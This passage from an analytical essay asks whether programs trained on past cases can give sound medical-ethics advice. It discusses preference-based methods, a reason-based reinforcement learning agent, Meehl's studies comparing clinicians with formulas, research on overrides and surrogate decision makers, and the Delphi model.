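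Before the birth, the parents met a neonatal intensivist, a pediatric cardiologist, a social worker and a care coordinator. The parents knew that nobody could predict the outcome precisely, but they wanted to discuss the range of possible outcomes so they could agree in advance how far to escalate care. They did not want their child to die young with severe disabilities after repeated operations and hospital stays. The team kept answering that "only time would tell".

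The parents sought a second opinion at another hospital and moved their care there. The second team could not offer specific predictions from data either, but gave rough estimates based on its experience with similarly complex cases. The parents then felt comfortable going ahead, and surgeons repaired the heart when the baby was eight days old. The doctors expected no further heart surgery before adulthood. They also expected delays in cognitive development, but did not know how severe these would be.

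Alexander and Carlisle use the case to argue that doctors who rely only on data leave patients without guidance when the condition is rare. They answer the worry that a doctor's opinion may pressure patients by saying that doctors can share it without coercion. By "physician judgment" they mean proficiency that doctors acquire through experience and practice, which is much closer to extending past cases than to weighing the reasons present in the case itself. The second team had no experience of this exact combination, so it fell back on a broader class of complex cases, as a program could. The first team behaved more like a program that declines to answer whenever it lacks a close match.

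The case is therefore better evidence that loosely similar cases can be useful than that clinicians can do without them. It is also about prognosis, since it was up to the parents to decide how far to escalate care. Alexander and Carlisle do not report the second team's estimates, so the baby's good outcome cannot confirm them. But the second team, unlike the first, answered the parents' question.

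### The five steps of *Moral AI*

In their book *Moral AI*, Jana Schaich Borg, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Vincent Conitzer describe a way to train moral advisors on people's judgments. Lindblom and Gustavsson summarise the method in five steps in *Computer programs for moral advice*. A choice between two patients who need the same donated kidney can illustrate these steps.

First, researchers survey people about what they think should count morally. Respondents might mention the years of life a patient would gain and the number of children who depend on the patient.

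Second, the researchers elicit how much each consideration weighs, for example by asking people to choose between pairs of patients. A common model gives each patient a score and turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

P(choose A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Suppose one participant's choices fit a weight of 0.1 for each year gained and 0.3 for each child. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no children, so A's score is 2.0. Patient B would gain 12 years and has two children, so B's score is 1.8. The model predicts a 0.55 probability that this participant will choose A.

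Third, they idealize the preferences to remove bias caused by ignorance. If a participant gave older patients low priority only because she wrongly believed that transplants always fail after 60, the researchers would try to work out what she would prefer if she knew the facts.

The fourth step is to aggregate individual preferences into a group judgment, and the choice of method can change the result. Suppose two participants favour A by 0.2 points each and a third favours B by 1.0. A majority vote selects A, but averaging the preferences favours B by 0.2 points.

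Finally, the researchers build a model of moral decision-making from the result and can apply it to patients whom no participant has considered.

Like the surveys that Demaree-Cotton and colleagues propose, this method can include closely balanced cases, and the idealizing step keeps the program from just copying people's answers. But the program would still lack a feature for any consideration that nobody mentioned in the survey, such as a patient having once donated a kidney to a stranger.

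### People who answer differently the second time

Two studies of kidney allocation raise doubts about fitting a fixed model to such answers. Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer co-wrote both, so the doubts do not come from opponents of the approach.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants who should receive a kidney, repeating the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks and changing only the order of presentation. In controversial scenarios, participants changed their answers about 10 to 18 percent of the time on average. They were less consistent when they found a decision difficult or took longer over it.

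Surveys usually ask each question once, so they may record an answer that the participant would not have given the next day. This is a problem both for predictors and for anyone who prefers human judgment. Suppose a participant gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 85 percent of the time, independently in each session. A model that always predicts her usual answer will agree with her 85 percent of the time, but any two of her own answers will agree only 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5 percent of the time. If her changes are only noise, the model represents her views more reliably than her own answer on a given day does.

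But if she changed her mind for a reason, the model preserves a view she has given up. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed twenty participants about why they would give a kidney to one patient over another. Participants weighed the same attributes differently, used various shortcuts to simplify the choice, and sometimes changed their opinions. Some also lacked confidence in their decisions, for instance because the description left out information they wanted.

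A weighted sum works well when people disagree about how much each factor matters, since each person can have their own weights, but it has more trouble with shortcuts. For example, someone might first compare how long each patient is likely to live, and consider the patients' children only if the difference is under five years. No fixed pair of weights reproduces that rule in every case, although a decision tree could. If someone changes their mind, the model needs new data. A participant who wants to know more has not yet reached the verdict that the model is supposed to learn. The participants in both studies judged hypothetical patients, so they could not get more information about them.

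### Preferences and reasons

In *Moral AI in Medical Decision Making* (*JME Practical Bioethics*, 2026), Lindblom and Gustavsson use three distinctions from moral philosophy to suggest a different starting point. They call the five-step method highly plausible and also want programs that give moral advice, so their criticism concerns how to build them.

Some researchers distinguish preferences from reasons, and argue that the training data should consist of information about reasons. Two people might both choose the younger of two patients, one because that patient would gain more years of life and the other because he dislikes old people. Only the first reason could justify the choice to the older patient. Knowing the reasons also helps with prediction. If the younger patient has a second disease and would gain fewer years than the older one, the first person will switch to the older patient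 and the second will not. Data on reasons could therefore help settle a new case when several patterns fit the past choices equally well.

Defenders of *Moral AI* can reply that idealized preferences already include reflection, so a dislike of old people would drop out at the third step. This reply works if someone has identified the dislike as a distorting influence. But correcting for ignorance alone might not remove it, because the second participant may know all the facts. To remove it, the researchers have to judge that it is a bad reason, so they need a view about which reasons are good before they can idealize the preferences.

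Ranking options also differs from deliberating about them. A participant who chooses between A and B produces a ranking, even if she would rather have asked whether B's brother could donate a kidney. Lindblom and Gustavsson think developers can work with a richer notion of deliberation, and of information, than preference elicitation contains. For example, researchers could let participants question a transplant surgeon and hear one another's objections, then record which point changed whose mind. Such data would cover several of the activities in the bedside example but take far longer to collect than survey answers.

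The third distinction is between prediction and judgment. Lindblom and Gustavsson warn that people who conflate the two may misinterpret a program's advice. An output of "isolate, 80 percent" could mean that four in five participants would probably isolate the woman, but a doctor might read it as a strong moral case for isolation. The moral case could be weak even if most participants would isolate her, since four people may each think isolation only marginally better while the fifth has noticed a decisive objection.

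The dispute has continued. Erik Gustavsson's staff page at Linköping University lists a second article from 2026, in which Lindblom and Gustavsson reply to Sinnott-Armstrong, Schaich Borg and Conitzer.

### Predicting a judgment that nobody has made

If a program always gave the verdict that a wise and well-informed clinician would reach, it would be as useful as the clinician's judgment, because patients would get the same treatment. But the program would have to match the clinician on new cases too, and whether a program fitted to past cases can do that is the point in dispute.

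Even the best possible predictor can use only the description it receives. Suppose 100 patients who refuse the same operation have identical forms. Doctors talk to all of them and find that 70 understand the operation and 30 misunderstand it. The doctors respect the 70 refusals and keep explaining the operation to the other 30. A program that sees only the forms can do no better than predict "respect" for all 100, which is wrong for 30 of them. A program that also received the patients' answers might do as well as the doctors, but someone would have to question the patients first.

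Now suppose that everyone has the same facts about the infectious woman, and the ethics committee will discuss her next week. The committee has never weighed danger to others against a lucid patient's refusal. Someone who knows the members well, including that they dislike coercion and that an outbreak two years ago frightened them, might still predict their verdict by thinking the case through as they would. The formula fitted to the hospital's past cases contains no model of how the members reason. A program with a good enough model could make the same forecast, but it would then be close to judging the case itself.

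So a predictor can sometimes match the committee's judgment in new kinds of cases, but only if it has more than the labels to learn from. It also needs information about the reasons behind them, or some other knowledge of what the committee cares about.

There may also be no verdict to predict yet. Some committee members may have no view until they discuss the woman, and the outcome may depend on who attends or who speaks first. The best forecast might then be a 60 percent chance that the committee will isolate her. Hospital managers could use that figure to decide whether to keep a single room free, but it is of little use to the committee, because members cannot decide how to vote by learning how they will probably vote.

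If the committee adopts the forecast anyway, the forecast comes true even though no one has weighed the danger. The verdict then enters the records, where it looks like any other. A program later trained on those records would count it as evidence of what ethics committees think about infectious patients.

### Justifying a verdict to the people it affects

Committees might well defer in this way. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* warns that doctors, patients and committee members may give a tool more authority than they have themselves because it represents many earlier committee decisions. The paper calls that authority highly questionable, since complex moral decisions usually have no objectively correct answer. Even someone who thinks such decisions do have correct answers should give the tool no special authority in the infectious woman's case if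 none of the earlier decisions involved danger to others.

Byrnes and Robinson point out in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* that health professionals owe patients good outcomes, information and privacy, and must also distribute resources fairly. When staff put one of these duties ahead of another, the person who loses out may want to know why. If they isolate the woman and cite only the program's output, she cannot tell whether they considered moving her neighbour. If they give a reason, she can dispute it, for example by pointing out that the laboratory tested the wrong sample or that staff let another infectious patient stay on the ward last month.

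METHAD's users can see from its map that beneficence outweighed autonomy, which is more than most programs show, but they cannot learn from the map why beneficence should outweigh autonomy.

*Justifiability and AI* doubts that anyone can automate justification. It argues that the descriptive facts used to train a model cannot determine which ethical principle to adopt or put first. Nobody has a "moral microscope" for observing moral facts, so in practice people often substitute whatever the majority believes. The argument does show that a decision is not right merely because most committees made it. But clinicians cannot observe moral facts either. They learned their priorities from parents, teachers and colleagues, and if facts about other people's opinions can never justify a priority, a clinician who cites her training has not justified hers. Her advantage over a model, if she has one,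 is that she can consider an objection to what she learned and change her mind.

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* goes further and argues that clinical judgment involves three responsibilities no AI can bear: for knowledge, for the relationship with the patient, and for practical wisdom. It cites the physician and ethicist Edmund Pellegrino, who held that a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility. A hospital may have good reason to want an accountable person behind each decision, but this does not establish premise 4, because a person can take full responsibility for a worse decision than a program would have recommended. The hospital could also have a doctor take responsibility for decisions she makes with a program's advice.

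### Teaching reasons to a delivery robot

Developers who follow Lindblom and Gustavsson's advice to start from reasons need a program that can learn those reasons. Lisa Dargasz built a simple one for *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, her 2025 master's thesis at Saarland University. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, with numerical rewards for good results. Dargasz added a separate unit that works out the agent's moral obligations before the agent acts.

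The agent operates in a simulated world with two shores joined by a narrow bridge, and its task is to carry a package from the northern shore to the southern one. People walk about and sometimes fall into the water, where they soon drown unless the agent rescues them. The agent can also push people off the bridge by colliding with them.

The unit stores reasons as rules, following John Horty's account of how reasons support obligations. One rule links a person in the water to an obligation to rescue them, and another links a person on the bridge to an obligation not to push them off. If the agent cannot meet both obligations, a ranking of the rules determines which comes first. Other components then carry out the resulting obligations. One method blocks any move that would break a prohibition, and a trained neural network can handle the rescue.

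The agent learns its rules from feedback by a "moral judge". At first it may deliver its package while someone drowns, because it has no rule about people in the water. The judge then tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds the rule. It learns rankings in the same way. Unlike an ordinary label, the judge's feedback includes the reason for the correction.

Dargasz tested a prototype in variants of the bridge world, including a larger one, and compared it with an agent trained on separate rewards for moral behaviour and for delivery. She reports that the prototype learned its obligations from feedback and acted on them. She calls the results promising but acknowledges shortcomings in the design and implementation.

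According to the thesis, what the agent learns carries over to any context with the same morally relevant facts. This is plausible because a rule such as "Rescue anyone in the water" does not mention the length of the bridge or the position of the package, so the agent does not have to relearn it when those change. An agent that learned only from rewards might have learned to behave well in only one layout. The rules thus help in unfamiliar surroundings where the same reasons still apply.

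The experiments offer much less support for Premise 2, which concerns situations in which the reasons themselves are new. The first person to fall into the water drowns before the judge's feedback can help. The judge in the experiments was also a program with fixed rules, so its feedback could convey only reasons its programmer had already thought of. Real judges would disagree with one another and might give inconsistent feedback.

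An agent can also apply a ranking too widely. In Dargasz's example, an agent learns to put rescue above the duty not to push, and so pushes one person off the bridge to save another from drowning. She thinks this is arguably sound reasoning, but many people would think it wrong to endanger a bystander this way. Even someone who accepts the verdict might reject it if five people were standing on the bridge. An agent whose rules mention only "a person on the bridge" would treat the two situations alike. In her thesis, Dargasz discusses the objection that her framework neglects consequences and their probabilities, and she leaves the handling of different classes of individuals to future work.

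On the hospital ward, such an agent could not decide about the infectious woman until a judge had named danger to others as a reason and ranked it. A clinician who has never treated such a patient can recognise that danger without feedback, but she still has to decide how much weight to give it, and she may decide badly.

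## Whether clinicians do better on the unusual case

Premise 4 is that clinicians can reach better answers than the extended pattern when a case is new. The example of the doctor at the bedside showed how they might do this, but not how often they succeed. Psychologists have compared professional judgment with simple formulas for about a century, mostly on questions where someone can later check the answer, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. The best known of these psychologists, Paul Meehl, also practised as a psychotherapist. His 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* favoured the formulas, but it also contains the standard example of when a person should overrule a formula.

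### The professor with a broken leg

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells the example of Professor Glotz, who goes to the movies on 90 percent of Fridays. This Friday he has a broken leg. The table of his past behaviour still gives 90 percent, but anyone who knows about the leg will lower the figure to nearly zero.

In a 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, Meehl explained why the formula would lack such a fact. He imagined a sociologist with 750 past cases, none of which included a broken leg. The broken leg is a missing feature, but the sociologist can take account of it without data on moviegoers with broken legs, because he knows that such injuries keep people from moving about and that going to the movies requires moving about. Critics of moral machines credit clinicians with this ability to apply general knowledge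 to a case that the records don't cover.

Meehl thought his colleagues claimed to see broken legs far too often. In *Why I Do Not Attend Case Conferences* (1973), he pointed out how unusual the example is. Anyone can check whether a leg is broken, and people know from wide experience what a broken leg does to mobility. Its effect hardly depends on anything else about the professor, and predicting it requires no doubtful theory. A therapist's hunch about what a patient's dream means has none of these advantages. In 1957, Meehl advised overruling a formula when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom.

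Facts this clear do come up in hospitals. If a nurse finds that staff copied the scores on a form from another patient's chart, she should ignore the program's verdict, and nobody needs a study to show that she is right. The case of the lucid woman with the spreading infection is harder. A laboratory can confirm that she is infectious, and everyone agrees that the danger to the ward is a reason to isolate her. But staff have to weigh that danger against her right to refuse, whereas nobody has to weigh a broken leg against the professor's love of films. People who know all the facts about the woman may still disagree about the result.

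### A century of comparisons

One of the earliest comparisons was of parole predictions in Illinois. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 factors, such as age and past employment, scored each prisoner 0 or 1 on every factor, and added up the scores. Recht reports how this formula compared with two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men. Of the men expected to keep their parole, the formula was correct for about 86 percent, and the psychiatrists for about 85 and 80 percent. Of those expected to break it, the formula was correct for about 51 percent, and the psychiatrists for about 30 and 51 percent. The psychiatrists could also mark a man as uncertain, while the formula made a prediction for everyone.

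By 1989, when Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the field in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, there were nearly 100 such studies. In virtually all of them, the statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians. One study they describe, by Leli and Filskov, tested whether clinicians could recognise progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence test results. A statistical rule identified 83 percent of new cases correctly. With the same data, inexperienced clinicians identified 63 percent and experienced ones 58 percent. When other clinicians also received the rule's conclusion and could accept or reject it, the inexperienced ones scored 68 percent and the experienced ones 75 percent, so both groups would have done better by always accepting it.

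The largest review is a 2000 meta-analysis by William Grove, David Zald and colleagues, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, which covers 136 studies of health and human behaviour. On average, mechanical methods were about 10 percent more accurate than clinicians. They were substantially better in 63 studies (46 percent), about equal in 65 (48 percent) and substantially worse in 8 (6 percent). In an early summary of this work (1996), Grove and Meehl give a hit rate of 60 percent against 50 as an example of a substantial difference. A later meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) covered 48 predictions. Statistical methods did better on 52 percent of them, clinicians did better on 10 percent, and the two performed comparably on 38 percent.

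In most of the 136 studies, clinicians had all the information the formula used and more. No study gave the formula more information than the clinicians. Clinicians therefore had a chance to spot decisive facts outside the formula, but they seldom did better than the formula. The formulas' advantage was larger when clinicians had interviewed the people concerned. This suggests that talking to a patient doesn't automatically improve the verdict, although an interview that aims to predict behaviour is different from one in which a doctor asks a patient why she is refusing a drip.

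Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where clinicians excel, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. They attribute these exceptions to chance and to the clinicians' extra information. Clinicians' experience and years of training made little difference to how they fared against the formulas.

Clinicians often object that a formula developed elsewhere may not suit their own patients. Grove and Meehl reply that if a formula is 20 percent more accurate than clinicians in several studies, it could lose 10 percent in a new clinic and still be more accurate than the clinicians there. They make an exception for a clinic that has positive reason to think its patients are extremely unlike those in the studies. Premise 4 is about patients who fall under that exception.

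### Why averages favour the formula

Recht argues that the formulas' success follows almost automatically from how researchers keep score. Suppose each prediction p gets a score S(p, y) once the outcome y, either 1 or 0, is known. Among N people, let n be the number who share a record x, and let q be the fraction of them whose outcome is 1. If everyone with the same record gets the same prediction p, the average score is a sum over all the different records:

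average score = sum of (n/N) × [q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)]

The best prediction for each record therefore depends only on the rate q and the scoring method. A statistical rule estimates q by counting past cases with similar records. For the 100 patients with identical forms, a program that always answers "respect" is right 70 times. A doctor who reads only the forms and follows her hunches might override 30 of the refusals. If her hunches are no better than chance, she will on average be right in 49 of the 70 cases where she respects the refusal and 9 of the 30 where she overrides it, a total of 58.

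The reasoning no longer holds once the doctor talks to the patients, because she then has information beyond x. Recht also stresses that Meehl limited his claim to questions with a few possible answers and machine-readable data. Meehl considered clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions, so his results do not count against the doctor who thought of offering tablets.

Formulas work only if the future resembles the past, and Recht writes that if outcomes are completely different from past experience, "both the clinician and the actuary are stuck". The statistician Austin Bradford Hill asked a related question in 1952: how could doctors learn anything from earlier patients if every patient were unique? Both are right about a case that resembles no earlier one. But the sociologist in Meehl's example was not stuck, because he knew about injuries in general even though he had no data on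 injured moviegoers.

Errors on rare cases have little effect on an overall score, so these studies could also have missed the ability that premise 4 attributes to clinicians. Suppose a formula is right in 80 percent of ordinary cases and 40 percent of unusual ones, while clinicians are right in 70 percent of both. If 2 percent of cases are unusual, the formula scores 79.2 percent overall and the clinicians score 70 percent.

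Using the formula for ordinary patients and a clinician for the rest would raise the total to 79.8 percent if someone sorted the patients correctly. The meta-analysis offers little evidence on whether clinicians can sort them correctly, because Grove and Meehl excluded studies in which clinicians could decline to predict the hardest cases while the formula had to predict them all. Meehl said someone should count how often clinicians turn out to be right when they say "this one is different."

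### When an override helps

For a yes-or-no verdict, the count Meehl asked for has a simple threshold. Overriding reverses the system's verdict, so it corrects an error if the system was wrong and creates one if the system was right. If clinicians override n of N cases, and the system was wrong in a fraction w of those n, then

change in accuracy = n × (2w − 1)/N

Overriding improves accuracy only if the system was wrong in more than half of the cases that clinicians override (w > 1/2).

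Suppose a system gives 1,000 verdicts, 800 of them right, and clinicians override 100.

| Errors among the 100 overridden verdicts | Corrected | Spoiled | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (what random overriding would give) | 20 | 80 | 74% |
| 30 | 30 | 70 | 76% |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 80% |
| 70 | 70 | 30 | 84% |

The clinicians whose overrides catch 30 of the system's errors have some skill, since they find 50 percent more errors than random choice would. They still lower accuracy from 80 to 76 percent. They may not notice the drop, because they will remember the 30 patients for whom the system was wrong.

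The threshold gets harder to reach as systems improve. If a system is right in 95 percent of 1,000 cases, it makes 50 errors, and clinicians who override 100 of its verdicts must catch every error just to break even. They would have to override less often as the system got better.

Accuracy counts all errors equally, but a hospital may not want to. Suppose that wrongly forcing a transfusion on a patient is four times as bad as wrongly withholding one. Overriding a recommendation to transfuse is then worthwhile whenever the system is wrong in more than one in five such cases. If all their overrides were of this kind, the clinicians in the table's second row would be right to make them, despite the fall in accuracy. When there are more than two options, clinicians have to choose the right alternative as well as recognize that the system is wrong.

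Overriding the formula for a broken leg easily passes the test, because the formula is wrong nearly every time someone has one. The clinicians in Leli and Filskov's study failed it. The experienced group scored 75 percent with the rule's advice, while the rule alone scored 83 percent, so per 100 cases the group changed eight more verdicts from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians find too many exceptions. They suggested that clinicians might gain an advantage by overriding the rule more cautiously, though nobody had studied this properly.

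### What happens when people override algorithms

Hospital researchers have studied overrides for about two decades, mainly those of computer warnings about drug orders. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) notes that these researchers mostly use the override rate to evaluate the warning system. A high rate could mean that the warnings are poor or that busy doctors have stopped reading them.

In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) reviewed prescription records to judge whether doctors were right to override medication warnings. Doctors overrode about half of the warnings, and 53 percent of those overrides were appropriate. That share ranged from 12 percent for warnings about kidney function to 92 percent for warnings about allergies, so the overall figure of just over half doesn't show how reliable overrides were for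 a particular type of warning. These warnings came from crude rules that flagged many harmless orders, so overriding them was easier to justify than overriding an accurate predictor would be.

Outside medicine, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. When they overrode an algorithm's recommendation, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and the other 10 percent did better. Some people can apparently tell when an algorithm is wrong, but most of these judges could not.

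Recent medical research has mostly compared human-AI teams with people or AI working alone. Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, reports on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved results when the people did better alone and worsened them when the AI did better alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which the magazine also cites, found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone or the best clinicians alone. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026), which summarizes a *JAMA* article, also raises the possibility that a supervising physician sometimes lowers accuracy. It adds that distrust of algorithmic advice appears in 75 percent of studies on the subject and is strongest among experts.

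These results suggest that many overrides fail the test, but they do not measure this directly. A doctor working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone by rejecting good advice, or worse than she would have done alone by accepting bad advice. Digital Health Insights (2026) describes two experiments in which doctors accepted bad advice, trusting an AI's classification of patients over their own evidence. To tell the two errors apart, researchers have to record the doctor's initial opinion, the AI's advice, the final decision and the true answer.

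Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* that an algorithm that is better than a physician can improve her decisions only where it disagrees with her, but physicians don't know what to do with advice that conflicts with their beliefs. The disagreement could mean that she has seen a "broken leg", an unusual fact the algorithm doesn't take into account, or that she has made a mistake, and she may feel equally sure of herself in either case.

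*Learning from Disagreement* proposes using overrides as training data, treating each as a sign of what the clinician prefers. That could help a system learn considerations its developers left out. But if most of a clinic's overrides are mistakes, the system will learn the mistakes too.

### What an unconscious patient would have wanted

In all these comparisons, someone could eventually find out who was right, for instance by checking whether the prisoner broke parole. But no later event settles whether staff ought to have forced a drip on a patient, since both sides may still disagree about it after the patient recovers.

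Predictions of what an incapacitated patient would have chosen are easier to study. Researchers ask people who can still speak for themselves which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, then ask each patient's surrogate (the person who would decide for them, usually a relative) to predict the answers. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 such studies, which contained 19,526 pairs of answers from 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than those assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy.

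Premise 4 is about clinicians, who usually know the patient less well. Coppola and colleagues (2001) found that relatives predicted the treatment preferences of elderly outpatients more accurately than physicians did. Hospital doctors who had no advance directive to read were the least accurate. An unconscious patient in intensive care often has a doctor in that position.

These figures made a statistical alternative attractive. In 2007 Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler tested the single rule that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. The rule predicted preferences about as accurately as surrogates did, although it used no information about the individual patient. In 2014 Annette Rid and Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would refine this approach by using survey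 data on how preferences vary with characteristics such as age, sex and religion.

### The patient whose values are unusual

A common objection to such predictors is that they treat the patient as a member of a group and therefore miss anyone whose values differ from the group's. Suppose 100 unconscious patients have the same recorded characteristics, and 80 of them would want a ventilator. A predictor that outputs "ventilate" for everyone is right about those 80 and wrong about the other 20. If relatives are right 68 percent of the time for both kinds of patient, they would be right about roughly 54 of the 80 and 14 of the 20, or 68 in total. The predictor is right about 12 more patients, but all its errors affect patients with minority views.

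A defender of predictors can reply that the wishes of the 26 or so patients in the majority whom the relatives got wrong also matter, and that there are more of these patients. This reply is strong if the aim is to respect as many patients' wishes as possible. It is weaker for someone who thinks each patient is owed a decision that responds to his own values, since the predictor has no chance of getting the twenty right.

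The assumption that relatives recognise unusual wishes as well as common ones also needs evidence. Fagerlin and colleagues (2001), in *Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments*, found that predictions often resembled the surrogates' own wishes. A daughter who would want a ventilator may therefore be especially likely to misjudge a father who would not.

Relatives sometimes know a fact as decisive as a broken leg. A man who watched his brother die on a ventilator may have told his daughter several times never to let that happen to him. If eight of the 20 patients in the minority had left such instructions, and relatives overruled the predictor only for those eight, the decisions would be right for 88 patients out of 100 instead of 80. If relatives also overruled it whenever they felt that the patient was different, they could easily lose the gain.

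Brian Earp, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues tried to answer the objection with a different kind of predictor in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They propose fine-tuning a large language model on material one person has produced, such as emails, social media posts and records of earlier treatment decisions. The man with the dead brother may have written about it to a friend, and a model trained on his letters could pick this up where a survey of men his age could not. They argue that such a system is feasible and ethically desirable, but they do not test one on patients, so there is no figure to compare with the surrogates' 68 percent.

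Personal data may help less with new situations than with unusual people. Someone's emails can show that he values independence without showing what he would give up to keep it, particularly if he never thought about serious illness. He might also have changed his mind once he fell ill. The surrogate studies have the same weakness, because they compare predictions with what people say about hypothetical illnesses while well enough to answer.

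### Clinicians who disagree with one another

No outcome or interview can establish what staff ought to do, so clinicians' answers to that question cannot be checked directly. But their disagreement limits how many of them can be right. If a yes-or-no question has one right answer and 60 percent of clinicians say yes while 40 percent say no, at most 60 percent are right. If they split evenly, half are right whichever answer is correct, which is no better than tossing a coin.

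*Determinants in Canadian Health Care Workers of the Decision to Withdraw Life Support From the Critically Ill* (1995), by Deborah Cook, Gordon Guyatt and colleagues, measured such disagreement. The researchers asked 1,361 intensive care doctors and nurses how aggressively to treat each of twelve described patients, on a scale from comfort measures alone to full intensive care. More than half of the respondents agreed on a level of care for only one of the twelve patients. For eight patients, more than 10 percent chose comfort measures alone and more than 10 percent chose full intensive care. Whether treatment continues for such patients may depend on which clinicians are on duty.

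Specialists in ethics also disagree. Ellen Fox and Carol Stocking (1993) asked ethics consultants whether to continue life-prolonging treatment for patients in a persistent vegetative state, who are awake but show no sign of awareness. The consultants' recommendations varied widely. Such cases were well known and much written about, so there is little reason to expect more agreement about a patient whose situation is new to everyone.

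In both studies, people responded alone to short written descriptions. A real committee can ask for more facts, and its members can correct one another. It can also decide by majority, which helps only if the members are more often right than wrong. If three members each have a 60 percent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. If an unfamiliar problem misleads them and each has a 40 percent chance, the majority is right only 35.2 percent of the time. Members who share the same training also tend to make the same mistakes, so a unanimous committee may be less reliable than it looks.

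Disagreement among ethicists limits how closely a program can match their labels, just as it limits how closely other ethicists can. METHAD's 75 percent agreement in testing would be disappointing if a second team of ethicists matched the same labels 95 percent of the time, but impressive if that team matched only 70 percent. Some disputes may also have several acceptable answers, a possibility Demaree-Cotton and colleagues consider for cases like Charlie Gard's. Premise 4 is false in such a case because there is no better answer for the clinician to reach.

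### What would test premise 4

A direct test would start with patients whose circumstances or values are unusual in ways that researchers specify in advance. This is feasible when the question is what patients want. Researchers could ask lucid patients with rare conditions or minority beliefs what they would choose, then compare the answers with predictions from relatives, doctors and a model trained without data from any similar patients. Before learning the patients' answers, the doctors would have to say which of the model's predictions they would override. The test would also have to include ordinary patients, to show how many of them the doctors mistook for exceptions.

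The existing comparisons are strong evidence against premise 4 as a claim about clinicians' judgment in general. On ordinary cases with a few possible answers, a good formula usually does at least as well as clinicians, even when they have more information. On unusual cases, a clinician who knows a decisive fact that the formula lacks will do better, as the broken leg example shows. When she has to weigh the new fact against others, the record of overrides gives no reason to assume that she will succeed, but that record comes almost entirely from ordinary cases and questions of prediction. Neither the studies of overrides nor the studies of surrogates provide any evidence about whether she or the program is more often right about what staff ought to do for the infectious woman.

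## Whether large language models share the weakness

A doctor who asks a chatbot about the lucid woman with the spreading infection can describe the danger to the ward, which METHAD's form has no field for, and mention the neighbour's chemotherapy. The chatbot may also suggest an option nobody has proposed, such as a single room. Large language models can therefore consider features and options that a program with a fixed form cannot, provided that someone gives them the relevant facts. It is less clear how they use those facts. A model might weigh the danger against this woman's right to refuse, or it might return the verdict that usually goes with stories about lucid patients who refuse treatment.

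Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, then adjust it to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Since 2024, many models have also written out their reasoning before they answer. All of this extends patterns in past text, so premise 1 is true in a broad sense. But the way a model is built does not settle premise 5, that the system cannot reason about the case itself. That premise is about what the trained model can do, and only experiments can test it.

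### Delphi

The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021. Users described an act, and Delphi returned a short verdict such as "it's wrong" or "it's rude". *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) claimed that Delphi showed "strong generalization capabilities in the face of novel ethical situations".

Delphi makes case-based predictions on a far larger scale than METHAD. Its developers took a language model with some training in common-sense questions and trained it further on 1.7 million moral judgments by crowdworkers, most of them educated white Americans. Delphi can respond to small changes in a description. It labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It labels mowing the lawn late at night as rude, but as okay if you live in the middle of nowhere.

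*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Machine Intelligence*) reports that Delphi matched the crowdworkers' verdicts on 92.8 percent of held-back items. GPT-4, which had no special training for the task, matched 79.5 percent. Part of that difference may come from GPT-4 disagreeing with these particular crowdworkers rather than judging badly.

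The held-back items came from the same datasets as the training items, so the 92.8 percent measures performance within the training distribution. To test Delphi beyond it, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations that add context to a simple act. The context always moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's. When the researchers also counted the size of the shift, agreement was 74.5 percent. These results are better evidence of generalization, although the situations concerned everyday matters such as phone calls and lawnmowers.

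Delphi also reached 86.9 percent accuracy after training on only a thousandth of the examples. It could hardly have learned that much about everyday morality from so few judgments, and most of the necessary knowledge must already have been in the language model. A program like METHAD, which starts with random weights, has no such prior knowledge.

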